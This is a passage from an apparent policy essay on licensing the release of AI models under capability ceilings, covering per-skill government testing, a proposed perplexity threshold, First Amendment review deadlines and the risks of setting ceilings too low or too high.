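The hybrid therefore stops American releases from raising the line past the ceiling, but it can't stop foreign releases from doing so. The hybrid also requires the government to test each skill separately. OpenAI has proposed basing shared thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Such a general measure might help officials decide which models to review, but it couldn't show that a model was above the ceiling in cyberattack and below it in biology.

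A license requirement for publication would also face the First Amendment objection that 4E091 avoided. To provide the speech protections Vagle recommends, the hybrid would need at least a firm deadline for the review and prompt access to a judge. If officials missed the deadline, they would have to go to court to stop the release.

Officials would probably set some ceilings wrongly at first. If a ceiling is too low, it delays developers and defenders who could have used the model, but officials can raise it. If it is too high, the developer publishes the model and nobody can undo the release. Officials therefore have a reason to start with low ceilings, especially in biology, where giving everyone the model helps defense the least.
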